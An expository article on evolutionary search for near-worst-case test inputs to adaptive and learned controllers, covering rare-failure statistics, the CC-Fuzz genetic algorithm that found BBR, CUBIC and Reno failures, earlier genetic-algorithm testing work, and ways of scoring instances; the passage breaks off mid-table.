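# Evolutionary Search for Near-Worst-Case Instances as a Stress Test for Adaptive and Learned Controllers

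## Rare failures and why random testing misses them

Evolutionary search for near-worst-case instances is a way of testing automatic controllers, such as programs that steer cars or allocate network capacity. A tester runs the controller in simulation on a batch of inputs, keeps those on which it did worst, alters and recombines them, and runs the controller again on the results. After many rounds, the batch contains inputs far harder than random sampling would be likely to produce. Engineers use the method because a controller that performs very well on average can still fail disastrously on a few inputs, and ordinary testing, which draws inputs at random, may need millions of runs to find one of them.

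### The set-up

A controller works in a closed loop. It measures something, acts, and by acting changes what it will measure next. For example, a driving program that brakes late gets closer to the car in front and must then respond to the shorter gap. To study crashes without crashing real cars, testers mostly replace the surroundings with a simulator, a program that computes how the world would respond to each action. The controller or algorithm they are testing is the *system under test*. One complete test input is an *instance*, written x, such as the shape of a race track or an hour of demands on a network.

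The *natural distribution*, P, describes how often each instance arises in ordinary use, which may be daily or once in a decade. A random test draws an instance from P. The tester also needs a rule for deciding whether a run failed. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from aviation, where a run fails if two aircraft are ever less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. When a yes or no is too coarse, a *severity* s(x) measures how badly the system did on instance x. For the two aircraft, a natural choice is how close they came.

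The notation for failures comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018). The outcome of a run on instance x is c(x, Z), which equals 1 if the run ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Z stands for all the randomness in the controller and its surroundings that the tester can neither see nor set. The *failure probability* is then p = E[c(X, Z)], the average outcome when X is drawn from P. Uesato and colleagues also assume that drawing an instance takes almost no resources compared with running the system on it, which is roughly the case when each run needs a paid test driver.

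Failures in such a loop are hard to foresee for several reasons. Corso and colleagues point out that a requirement like "do not hit a pedestrian" concerns the car and the pedestrian together, so inspecting the controller alone cannot show whether the car meets it. A failure is also a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. If a disturbance can take ten values at each of a hundred time steps, there are 10^100 instances. Finally, testing often begins after engineers have already removed the common failures, so only the rare ones remain.

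### Controllers that adapt and controllers that learn

A simple controller applies one fixed formula for ever. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the engineering definition to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender described a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters in the direction of better performance. The motive was the autopilot, because a fast aircraft passes through conditions that no single setting suits. One early recipe, the MIT rule of 1958, changes a parameter θ at the rate

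dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

where e is the gap between what the aircraft does and what it should do, and k sets the speed of adjustment. In words, the rule pushes θ whichever way shrinks the error. That sounds unimpeachable, and it could make the whole loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Designers then derived new rules from stability proofs. By the early 1980s researchers had found that these too were not robust to outside disturbances, or to behaviour of the aircraft that the designer's model left out, and a further round of repairs followed.

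An adaptive controller's parameters depend on its recent history, so the same gust of wind can hit it when it is well tuned or badly tuned. Each test instance therefore has to include the whole sequence of conditions leading up to the gust.

A learned controller gets its rule from data, often through reinforcement learning. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights of a neural network until the reward is high. Nobody writes the resulting rule down, and the average reward is a poor predictor of how any single run will go. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) started a simulated walking robot several times from nearly the same pose, changing only the angle of its torso by 0.0005 degrees. Neither the simulator nor the controller contained any randomness. After 50 steps of a 1,000-step run, the robot's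 states had drifted far apart between runs, and the total rewards differed widely.

The standard measure of this effect is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. The distance between two nearly identical runs changes roughly as e^(λt), so small differences grow when λ is positive and shrink when it is negative. Young and Pugeault measured λ = 0 in every environment with a controller that did nothing, so the instability came from the learned controllers. All three of the training methods they tried gave positive exponents on the walking and running tasks. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three gave negative exponents. They also found that adding a penalty on λ during training reduced the chaos, so learning does not inevitably produce it.

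Averaging almost inevitably hides this kind of behaviour. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes two runs under identical commands, one of which reaches the goal while the other fails. Their mean is a middling score that neither run could produce.

### Average, worst and near-worst

The *average case* is the mean severity over the natural distribution, E[s(X)]. The *worst case* is s*, the greatest severity that any valid instance produces, however rare the instance. Establishing s* requires either running every instance or proving it mathematically, and Corso and colleagues note that formal proof often does not scale to large systems. Testers therefore settle for a *near-worst-case instance*, one whose severity is close to s*, without proving that no other instance is worse.

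"Close" can mean two things here, and the two can differ greatly. Closeness by margin means s(x) ≥ s* − δ for some small δ, so the damage is nearly as great as it can be. Closeness by rank means that x belongs to a small fraction of the worst instances, such as the worst 1%, measured by probability under P.

Random testing is good at finding instances that rank among the worst. The chance that n random draws all miss the worst 1% is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 runs give a 95% chance of finding one of these instances, however large the space. But very few of the worst 1% may be dangerous. A simulated humanoid robot that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes (an episode is one complete run). The worst 1% of those episodes is 1,100 of them, and the robot stayed on its feet in 1,099. A tester who stopped after 300 runs would very probably have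 found an instance from the worst 1% without learning that the robot could fall.

### What a clean record is worth

If each run fails independently with probability p, then n random runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, written for small clinical trials, uses this expression to bound p after n runs without a failure. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a record would have only probability α, so (1 − p)^n = α and p = 1 − α^(1/n). For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, whose natural logarithm is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. At 95% confidence, a thousand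 runs without a failure show only that p is below about 0.3%.

By the same rule, supporting a safety claim that p is below ε takes about 3/ε runs without a failure. Uesato and colleagues put the requirement at 1/ε or more, which is the right order of magnitude, but a system with p = ε still has a 37% chance of completing 1/ε runs without failing.

They illustrate the problem with a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. If each clean mile counts as +1 and each crash as −100 million, a car that crashes twice per 100 million miles has a true average of about −1 per mile. But a test of a million miles has a 98% chance of containing no crash, in which case the measured average is +1. So random testing can get even the average wrong if the average depends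 on an event too rare to show up in the sample.

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and therefore some 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, so the shorter distance is now within reach. But the 275-million-mile calculation also assumes that no deaths occur and that the system stays the same throughout, whereas developers keep changing their software.

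Simulation is cheaper than driving, and the arithmetic still bites. The humanoid is the clearest example. The figure of one fall per 110,000 episodes is the median of five separately trained controllers, which ranged from one in 60,000 to one in 180,000. Training had taken somewhat under 300,000 episodes. Suppose a tester matches that generously and runs 300,000 random episodes on the median controller. The chance of seeing no fall at all is (1 − 1/110,000)^300,000, or about 6.5%. For the most reliable of the five it is 19%. Few testers spend as much on evaluation as on training, and with smaller budgets a clean record becomes the likely result:

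| Random episodes | Chance of seeing no fall (true rate 1 in 110,000) | What a clean record would show, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.1% | fewer than 1 fall in 333 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | fewer than 1 in 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 40.3% | fewer than 1 in 33,333 |
| 300,000 | 6.5% | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| 330,000 | 5.0% | fewer than 1 in 110,000 |

The right-hand column is accurate, but seeing no failures in 10,000 runs does not show that a controller never fails.

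Rare failures also make it hard to choose between controllers by random testing. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller, saved at intervals during training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Reliability did not rise steadily with training, so the most recent version was not necessarily the most reliable.

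A high score on held-out data (examples kept back from training) is also an average over random draws, so it can miss rare failures too. In *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) tested a traffic controller built on a language model that scored above 99.5% on held-out demands. They found a valid set of demands on which it left more than half of the network's traffic unrouted relative to the best solution.

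These calculations all depend on the distribution the random draws come from. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines programs that language models write to reproduce the rules of a game. The check compares each program with the real game over random play. If a rule comes into force with probability r per draw, N draws miss it with probability (1 − r)^N, the same formula as before. But a rule that random players almost never trigger may matter a great deal once the players are competent. An event can be rare in the test and common in use, and the 3/n bound applies only to its rate in the test.

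### Steering the tests

A tester does not have to draw instances at random from P. If running the system is slow and proposing instances is quick, it makes sense to propose many and run the ones that look dangerous. Corso and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the tester defines a measure of how safe each run was and searches for instances that lower it. For example, if the cars pass ten metres apart in one simulated drive and ten centimetres apart in another, a yes-or-no rule scores both drives as successes. A graded measure scores the second as less safe, and small changes to that drive are more likely to produce a collision.

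The rarer the failures, the more a targeted search can gain over random testing. If one random run in five fails, no method can find failures more than five times as fast per run. When failures were far rarer, Uesato and colleagues cut the median search for a fall from 110,000 episodes to 33 by using a learned predictor of failure to choose the starting poses. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports up to twice as many failures as random sampling across driving, object handling and four-legged walking. A targeted search finds failures more often than they naturally occur, so its raw failure count overstates p.

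Evolutionary search is one way to steer tests toward rare failures. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), a genetic algorithm, which generates new test inputs from the worst found so far, concentrated its tests near a robot's motor limits. These tests exposed a difference between two versions of the controller that the overall results of random testing had obscured. The testers already knew about the defect, so this was more a check on the method than a discovery. It also shows that the method depends on bad inputs having neighbours that also tend to be bad. This holds near motor limits, but it may not hold for a walking robot whose reward changes sharply with a 0.0005-degree change in torso angle.

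## The evolutionary search loop, followed through on internet congestion control

*CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search for network conditions that cripple the programs that set how fast data is sent over the internet. The algorithm is small enough to follow from end to end.

### What congestion control does

A computer that sends a large file cuts it into packets, typically of about 1,500 bytes. The slowest link along the route, the bottleneck, has a queue in front of it. If packets arrive faster than the link can carry them, the queue grows and every packet takes longer. Once the queue is full, the router drops whatever arrives next. If packets arrive too slowly, some of the link's capacity goes unused. The sender cannot see the bottleneck or the other traffic that shares it. It can only use the acknowledgements (ACKs) that the receiver sends back to measure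 the round-trip time and infer which packets were lost.

Congestion control turns these signals into a sending rate, often by setting a congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data the sender may have in transit. It is an adaptive controller in a closed loop, because sending faster lengthens the queue, which changes the delays and losses that the controller uses to make its next decision.

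Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, sort the many versions of congestion control by the signal they use. Reno and CUBIC are loss-based, meaning they widen the window until a packet is lost and then cut it, Reno by 50% and CUBIC by 30%. Vegas slows down when the round-trip time rises. BBR, from Google, sets its rate from continual estimates of the bottleneck's bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time. More recent designs such as Orca use a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for part of the decision. Ray and Seshan tested three hand-written algorithms, Reno, CUBIC and BBR. Each instance in their tests is a record of network conditions over a whole run.

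### Writing a network down as a list of times

In CC-Fuzz's simulated network, the sender under test and a source of competing traffic feed one fixed-size queue, which empties into a bottleneck link with a 20-millisecond delay. The search has two modes. In link mode, it varies the link's speed over time. In traffic mode, it varies the competing traffic while the link runs at a steady 12 megabits per second.

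Ray and Seshan kept the link and traffic modes separate because they cause different kinds of harm. A link that freezes can delay a packet for any length of time. Competing traffic can fill the queue and force losses, but the delay it adds is limited because a full queue drains in a fixed time at a steady link rate. What counts as realistic also differs, since a real link's speed varies only so much over the long run, while real competing traffic can be arbitrarily hostile.

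The search encodes a link trace as a list of the times at which the link takes a packet off the queue and transmits it. With 1,500-byte packets, 12 megabits per second is 1,000 packets per second, so a five-second trace at that speed contains 5,000 times. Evenly spaced times describe a steady link, while a gap followed by a cluster describes one that pauses and then catches up. The number of packets in a trace is fixed, so the average speed is too.

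Useful lists of this kind are hard to generate at random. If the generator drew each of the 5,000 times independently and uniformly, every half-second would contain roughly 500 of them, and the link would never slow down. If it allowed any arrangement, it could put every packet in the last second, and no controller could do anything about the first four seconds.

Ray and Seshan's generator, DISTPACKETS, steers between the two by recursion. Given a number of packets and a time interval, it picks a random moment in the interval and a random number of packets to go before that moment, leaving the rest to go after. If the packet rate on either side is more than twice or less than half the rate over the whole interval, it discards the split and draws again. Otherwise it calls itself on each side. The recursion stops when an interval contains no packets or only one, which goes in the middle.

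For example, the generator might have to spread 5,000 packets over five seconds, an average of 1,000 per second. If it splits the interval at two seconds and puts 3,000 packets before the split, the rates are 1,500 per second before and 667 after. Both are within the limits, so the generator keeps the split. If it put 4,500 packets before the split, the first rate would be 2,250 per second, which is above the limit, and the generator would draw again.

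The generator skips the check for pieces shorter than a threshold (50 milliseconds in the traces that Ray and Seshan plot), so packets can bunch up freely over short intervals, as they do on real links. The limits are also looser than they first appear, because the generator compares each piece with the one it was divided from, not with the whole trace. A third of a five-second trace can run at double the average speed, and a third of that third can double again, so about half a second can run at four times the average. The generator therefore restrains slow drifts in speed much more than brief surges.

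### From one generation to the next

The first pool has 500 generated traces. CC-Fuzz runs the controller on each one in the network simulator ns-3 and gives the trace a fitness score. When the target is low throughput, CC-Fuzz divides the run into short windows and bases the score on the average throughput of the slowest 20%. Scoring by overall throughput would favour traces that cause early stalls, because these reduce the total data sent the most, and the pool would fill with similar traces.

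In the next step, selection, CC-Fuzz ranks the traces from most to least damaging and gives each a weight of 1/rank. In a group of 25, the weights add up to about 3.8, so each draw picks the top trace 26% of the time, the second 13% of the time and the last 1% of the time. Because the weights depend only on rank, a top trace that is far more damaging than the second gets no more offspring than one that is only slightly more damaging, and mild traces always keep some chance of contributing.

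To mutate a link trace, CC-Fuzz cuts it at a random point, picks one side at random, and reruns DISTPACKETS on that side with the same number of packets, leaving the other side unchanged. This preserves the total number of packets and the average speed of each side, so the trace stays within the generator's limits. If each mutation could move a trace slightly past those limits, a few hundred generations of selection for damage would push the traces far outside them.

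The choice of side determines whether the controller reaches the cut in the same state as before. If CC-Fuzz redraws the later part, it does, because the simulation is repeatable. The search can therefore keep an opening that put the controller in a difficult state and try different continuations. Redrawing the earlier part changes the state in which the controller meets everything that follows, so a small edit to the list can change the outcome completely.

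Crossover combines two parents, usually by joining the start of one to the end of the other. CC-Fuzz does not do this with link traces. Suppose one trace sends 3,000 packets in its first half and 2,000 in its second, and another sends 2,000 and then 3,000. Joining the two fast halves gives 6,000 packets, and joining the two slow halves gives 4,000. A search for low throughput would quickly come to favor traces with fewer packets, from which we would learn nothing about the controller. Ray and Seshan saw no obvious way to merge two traces that would preserve both the total number of packets and the limits on the rate.

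Competing traffic doesn't have to preserve such totals, so in traffic mode the generator drops the limits on local rates and lets the number of packets vary up to a maximum. Crossover picks a cut by packet count and joins the earlier packet times of one parent to the later ones of the other. The fitness score also deducts points for every packet the traffic trace uses and every packet the queue discards, so the search tends toward the smallest amount of traffic that still hurts performance.

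CC-Fuzz divides the 500 traces among 20 islands (25 each if the division is even), and each island runs its own selection. Every ten generations, 10% of the traces migrate to other islands. In a single pool, the descendants of one early success can crowd out all other traces within a few generations. Isolation gives a slower but more promising line of traces time to develop, and migration later spreads the successful ones. On each island, the best trace passes unchanged into the next generation, so the best score never falls. Crossovers supply 30% of the new pool where the mode allows them, and mutations supply the rest. The loop then returns to evaluation and repeats until the scores settle.

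### How BBR came to a stop

After a few generations against BBR, CC-Fuzz produced traces on which the controller slowed down and never recovered. A trace alone does not explain a failure, so Ray and Seshan searched the simulator's code and logs for the cause.

BBR measures bandwidth in rounds, each meant to last one round trip. It sends at 1.25 times its bandwidth estimate for one round, at 0.75 times for the next, and at the estimate for six more. In each round it measures how fast data is arriving, and its estimate is the highest measurement from the last ten rounds. Taking the maximum makes sense because most disturbances make a link look slower than it is.

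To tell when a round has ended, BBR stores with each packet the number of bytes delivered by the time that packet left. When a round starts, BBR notes the current count. An ACK for a packet whose stored count has reached that number must belong to a packet sent after the round began, so a round trip has passed. The stall begins when a retransmission corrupts the stored count:

1. The network drops a packet. The sender notices and sends it again, and the network drops the second copy as well.
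2. No ACK comes, and after a timeout of at least one second the sender transmits the packet a third time. It also starts to resend other packets that it now presumes lost.
3. Some of those packets had in fact arrived, and their ACKs are on the way. When the sender resends one of them, it overwrites the stored count with the current, higher one.
4. The ACK for the original copy arrives a moment later. BBR matches it to the new record, finds a high count, and ends the round almost as soon as it began.
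5. The bandwidth measurement for this false round covers only the interval between the needless retransmission and the ACK, and it can come out very low.
6. The same thing happens with the next packet, and the next. After ten false rounds, every genuine measurement has dropped out of the ten-round window, and the estimate collapses.

When BBR's bandwidth estimate is very low, it sends very few packets. Receivers commonly delay an ACK so it can cover more than one packet, and at such low rates the delay makes the link look even slower. BBR then lowers its rate again, so the stall becomes permanent.

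A person writing tests by hand probably wouldn't think of this failure, because it requires two losses of the same packet, a timeout, and a run of ACKs that arrive just after the sender has stopped waiting for them. Both modes of the search found it. Ray and Seshan then patched BBR so that a timeout triggers one of its routine slow phases, which gives the late ACKs time to arrive before the sender resends anything. When they ran the search against the patched version, throughput was slightly lower but BBR no longer got stuck.

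Changing only the score let the search look for a different kind of failure. When the score rewarded long delays, the search found traffic that filled the queue just before BBR started, so BBR never measured the true round-trip time. A second burst right after the start-up phase made the queue grow faster.

### A simulator's bug and an old attack

CUBIC's failure also began when the same packet was lost twice. After the timeout, CUBIC restarts at a low sending rate, and when the third copy of the packet arrives, a single ACK covers a large backlog. CUBIC should then widen its window only up to a set threshold, but the ns-3 version left out that check. It sent nearly a second's worth of data at once, lost much of it, and had to restart again. The search had found a real bug in the simulator's version of CUBIC. Linux's version, which carries real traffic, does the calculation correctly.

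Against Reno, the search found the low-rate attack, which researchers have known about since 2003. Short bursts of traffic, timed to coincide with each retransmission, cause the network to drop the same packets repeatedly. Reno waits longer after every failure, so an attacker can shut it down with very little traffic. In the CC-Fuzz run, Reno never sped up after its initial phase. This result is a useful check on the search because it started without any description of the attack.

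Ray and Seshan also tested ns-3's copy of BBR, so the CUBIC result raises the question of whether the real BBR has the problem they found. There is some evidence that it can stall in a similar way. Kumar (2022), in *Question on Strange BBR Behavior*, described 25 transfers of 40 gigabytes each from a Google data centre in Finland to an Amazon one in Singapore, two of which got stuck. Stalled connections on such routes ran at about 100 kilobits per second instead of the usual several gigabits, sometimes for hours. Neal Cardwell of Google's BBR team attributed this to a bad interaction between loss recovery and the way BBR labels measurements taken when the sender has too little data to send. Ray and Seshan thought it might be the same problem as theirs. Both diagnoses involve loss recovery but differ in the details, and nobody in the discussion settled whether the problem was the same. Another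 participant asked there in June 2024 whether a fix existed and received no answer.

### BBR since 2022

Google released a third version of BBR in July 2023. Cardwell (2023), in *Linux TCP BBRv3 open source release and IETF 117 talk*, wrote that it fixed important problems in how connections converge on a bandwidth. The current specification, *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), is a draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It takes the bandwidth estimate as the maximum over two full probing cycles, whereas the version CC-Fuzz tested used ten rounds. Ten false rounds in quick succession therefore need not displace the genuine measurements.

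The rule for counting rounds has not changed, however. The draft acknowledges that after a retransmission, an ACK in TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, may not show which copy of the data arrived. It allows a sender to discard any measurement that covers less time than the shortest round trip seen so far, or to skip measurements on resent data. The newer protocol QUIC avoids this problem because its ACKs identify which copy arrived.

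*BBR Congestion Control Draft*, a presentation of the same draft by Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026), lists a further change: BBR now saves part of its state when it starts to recover from a loss, and restores it if the loss turns out not to have happened. The saved values do not include the long-run bandwidth maximum, the estimate that collapsed in the CC-Fuzz traces, so the draft makes the stall less likely but does not rule it out.

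Many machines do not run BBR v3 anyway. Ahsan (2025), in *BBR v3 latest status*, pointed out that it had not reached the main Linux kernel, and Cardwell replied that there was no new release to announce. The header of the kernel's *Bottleneck Bandwidth and RTT (BBR) congestion control* source file still defines the bandwidth estimate as the maximum delivery rate over ten round trips.

Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about real code in *AdvNet*, which ran a genetic algorithm against Linux itself over an emulated network. They did not report the CC-Fuzz stall, but they found other ways to make BBR fail. In one, the search held the round-trip time high for about a second and then cut it sharply, so that later packets overtook earlier ones. BBR's steady packet spacing produced a sequence of events that Linux's receiving code mishandled, and the receiver kept requesting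 data it already had. In another, one of two connections sharing a link ran normally for 40 to 80 seconds, then dropped to one packet at a time and stayed there until the experiment ended. A BBR maintainer confirmed this second problem.

With a more recent kernel from Google's team, the search no longer found the receiver bug, but it did find conditions in which the first version of BBR achieved more than five times the throughput of the third. Ahmed and colleagues also let each version compete with CUBIC. In some conditions CUBIC got 12 times the throughput of the first version, but when they substituted the third, BBR got 11.6 times the throughput of CUBIC. Fixing a controller can evidently move a problem to the traffic that competes with it.

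### Where the search runs into trouble

CC-Fuzz tends to converge on whichever bug is easiest to trigger, and the islands do not prevent this. Once the search finds one way to cause low throughput, variants of it outscore everything else. Ray and Seshan suggest fixing that bug and running the search again, or deducting points for its symptoms. Later researchers have built variety into the search itself.

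The resulting traces can also be hard to interpret. Traffic traces contained little irrelevant detail because the score penalised every unnecessary packet. Link traces have a fixed number of packets, so irrelevant variations in timing survive alongside the few changes that matter. CC-Fuzz can smooth the packet times slightly in each generation, which gradually evens out the parts of a trace that do not hurt the controller. Even so, Ray and Seshan found the link trace for the BBR stall harder to interpret than the traffic trace. Some traces are also unfair. For example, a link that is slow at first and fast later reduces almost any controller's throughput. Ray and Seshan proposed checking whether other controllers cope with the same trace, which is close to scoring by regret.

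If the same trace scores differently from run to run, selection favors traces that scored well by chance, and the search may take much longer to converge or never converge. This was one reason for using a simulator, which repeats a run exactly. If a controller makes random choices of its own, the tester also has to fix its random seed.

Ahmed and colleagues had noisy scores because real programs on a real machine never run with exactly the same timing twice. The trace with the highest recorded score did considerably worse when they tested it again. This is expected because the highest of hundreds of noisy scores probably belongs to a trace that is hard for the controller and whose score was also raised by chance. They now reserve the last 10% of the time for retesting. They rerun each of the best 25 traces, drop the lower half, and repeat until no more than five are left, then divide the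 remaining runs among those. The trace chosen this way scored 26% higher than the one chosen without retesting.

The same experiments cast some doubt on packet times as an encoding. Ahmed and colleagues describe a network by a short list of intervals, each with a bandwidth, a delay and a duration. Any value within its bounds is legal, so they can cross and mutate these lists freely without a special generator. CC-Fuzz's code was unavailable, so they rebuilt its encoding inside their own system. The scores below give the share of available throughput that the controller failed to use on the worst trace found:

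| Controller | Intervals of bandwidth and delay | Packet times |
|---|---|---|
| BBR | 79% | 14% |
| CUBIC | 46% | 30% |
| Vegas | 85% | 27% |
| Reno | 41% | 29% |

The comparison is not entirely fair to CC-Fuzz. The rebuilt version had between 25 and 100 packet times, whereas CC-Fuzz's own traces need about 1,000 per second, and it did not use islands. But lengthening the list from 25 to 100 times lowered the score against BBR from 14% to 6%. A longer list gives the search more values to optimize within the same hour. The shorter encoding, however, cannot express a failure that depends on the exact timing of individual packets.

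Ray and Seshan did not compare their evolutionary search with random generation, but Ahmed and colleagues did. When each method ran for an hour, the genetic algorithm's scores were 23% higher on average. That gain is modest next to the thousandfold savings that Uesato and colleagues achieved with their falling robot, although the two figures measure different things. A smaller gain makes sense here because poor performance was not rare. The search found conditions that put one Linux controller clearly behind another in 448 of 544 comparisons, so random generation was less likely to miss such conditions.

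None of these tests included a learned controller. Chen and colleagues did test learned controllers, using a different kind of search, a reinforcement-learning program that varies the bandwidth while the controller runs. Under its traces, two learned controllers used 7% and 12% less of the available bandwidth than usual, while four hand-written ones used 17% to 30% less. TCP LP had the largest drop, but part of that reflects its purpose, since it is designed to give way to other traffic. On this evidence, the learned controllers coped better because they followed changes in bandwidth more closely than fixed rules allowed.

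### Earlier searches of the same kind

The method is about thirty years older than CC-Fuzz. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) traces it to 1992, when Alan Schultz and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory used a genetic algorithm to find weaknesses in the controllers of autonomous aircraft. In a later paper, *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) describe the instances as fault scenarios, which are combinations of faults in a simulated vehicle. They searched for the smallest set of faults that would degrade the vehicle's performance and the largest set that it could tolerate. The first search is useful for the same reason as CC-Fuzz's minimal traffic traces, since an engineer can learn more from two faults that cause a crash than from twenty. The US Navy had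 a practical interest in such methods because, as Davies, McMaster and Stark noted in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, there was no rigorous way to test the expert systems then being built to advise pilots in combat.

Computer scientists applied the idea to the theory of online algorithms, which must handle each item as it arrives without knowing what comes next. A simple example is packing items into bins of size 1 by putting each item into the first bin with room. If items of size 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 arrive in that order, the two small ones share a bin and each large one needs its own, so the rule uses three bins. Someone who knew the whole list could pair each small item with a large one and use two, so this list proves that the rule can need 50% more bins than necessary. Kosoresow and Johnson (2002), in *Finding Worst-Case Instances of, and Lower Bounds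 for, Online Algorithms*, used genetic algorithms to look for such lists. A companion paper, *Worst-Case Instances and Lower Bounds via Genetic Algorithms*, presents the search as an experimental tool for analysing algorithms, which otherwise relies on proof.

Langdon and Poli (2007), in *Evolving Problems to Learn About Particle Swarm Optimizers and Other Search Algorithms*, used evolution to test optimisers, programs that look for the highest point of a mathematical landscape. Every optimiser was already known to do badly on some landscapes, so finding one proves little. Langdon and Poli wanted to use the landscapes to explain why optimisers fail. Each candidate was a formula giving the height at every point of a square, and its fitness was the difference in performance between two optimisers that searched it. They limited the square to about four million points so that they could check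 every one and be certain which was highest.

Most of their experiments involved particle swarms, in which a group of moving points is pulled toward the best places found so far. On one evolved landscape, a gentle slope, a swarm of 10 needed 420 evaluations to reach the top and a swarm of 100 needed 1,100, because the extra particles added little information. On another, a false peak lay in the middle of the starting area with the true ones just outside it. The small swarm was usually drawn to the false peak and took more than three times as many evaluations as the large one. A third landscape had a single narrow peak that the particles could easily miss at the start. A swarm with a speed limit of 10 found it in all 100 runs, but a swarm with a limit of 1 failed in 27 of 100, even after 1,000 generations. Since the landscape was the same in both cases, the lower speed limit caused the failures.

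## How an instance is scored

The score determines which instances an evolutionary search finds. Changing the score in CC-Fuzz, for example, shifted the search from instances that cause stalls to ones that cause long queues. A badly chosen score can lead the search to instances the tester didn't want.

A pass-or-fail score can't guide the search until the first failure appears. For the humanoid robot from the first section, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the first 500 random starting poses leads to a fall. In that case all 500 score zero, so the search selects parents at random and does no better than random testing.

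### Measuring how close a run came to failing

Researchers testing autonomous driving systems usually score a run by the smallest distance between the car under test and any other object. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, use this distance both to guide the search and to decide whether a run failed, counting it as a failure if the distance is zero or close to zero.

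Distance does not account for speed, though. A car that creeps past a parked van with half a metre to spare is in less danger than one that is 30 metres behind a stationary lorry and approaching it at 30 metres per second. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is one second for the car approaching the lorry. But a car that follows two metres behind another at exactly the same speed is also in danger, and its time to collision is infinite.

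Many controllers have nothing to collide with, so their instances need other scores. In *Search-Based Automated Testing of Continuous Controllers*, Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues (2014) worked with the car-parts maker Delphi on controllers that move a physical quantity, such as the position of a valve, to a desired value. Each test holds one target for half the run and then switches to another, so an instance is two numbers. They turned the engineers' requirements into separate scores, including the largest error that remains after a deadline and the standard deviation of the valve's position once it should have settled. A valve that sticks halfway has a standard deviation of zero, so the fault shows up only in the error score. On an industrial air-compressor controller, searches with these scores produced worse cases than the company's experts had devised by hand.

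### Margins from temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It builds them from simple conditions using "and", "or" and "not", and operators such as "always" and "eventually". The *robustness* of a run, ρ, is the margin by which it meets the requirement. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives the rules for computing it. The condition x − 3 > 0 scores x − 3, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" works like repeated "and", so it takes the minimum over time, while "eventually" takes the maximum.

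Suppose a car must keep a gap d of more than 3 metres from second 0 to second 3:

φ = always[0, 3] (d − 3 > 0)

ρ(φ) = the minimum of d(t) − 3 over t = 0, 1, 2, 3

If the gaps are 9, 5, 3.5 and 6 metres, the margins are 6, 2, 0.5 and 3, so ρ = 0.5 and the car has met the requirement with half a metre to spare. If the third gap is 2 metres instead, ρ = −1. A run satisfies the requirement whenever ρ is positive and violates it whenever ρ is negative. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this as a theorem for the general case. A tester can therefore look for failures by reducing ρ until it becomes negative. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) credits this graded version of the logic with starting research on finding violations by optimisation.

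Because ρ is a minimum over time, it is a rather coarse measure. A car that stays 3.5 metres from danger throughout scores 0.5, the same as one that comes that close only for a moment, and small changes at any time other than the closest approach don't change the score.

Variables on different scales can also distort the score. The rule for aircraft from the first section forbids a horizontal separation h below 500 feet together with a vertical separation v below 100 feet. Its margin at each moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100. With the aircraft 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the two terms are 2,500 and 50, so the score is 2,500. Bringing both aircraft to the same altitude would make the encounter far more dangerous but leave the score unchanged. Corso and colleagues describe remedies that include rescaling the variables, which requires knowing their ranges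 in advance, and scoring each variable separately, with an algorithm choosing which to pursue in each round.

### Raw cost and regret

All the scores so far measure how badly a run went, and a run can go badly through no fault of the controller. The figures below are invented for illustration. They give performance out of 100 on three networks, for the controller under test and for the best of several reference policies:

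| Network (illustrative) | Controller | Best reference | Regret | Regret as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 5 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Clean link | 95 | 97 | 2 | 2% |
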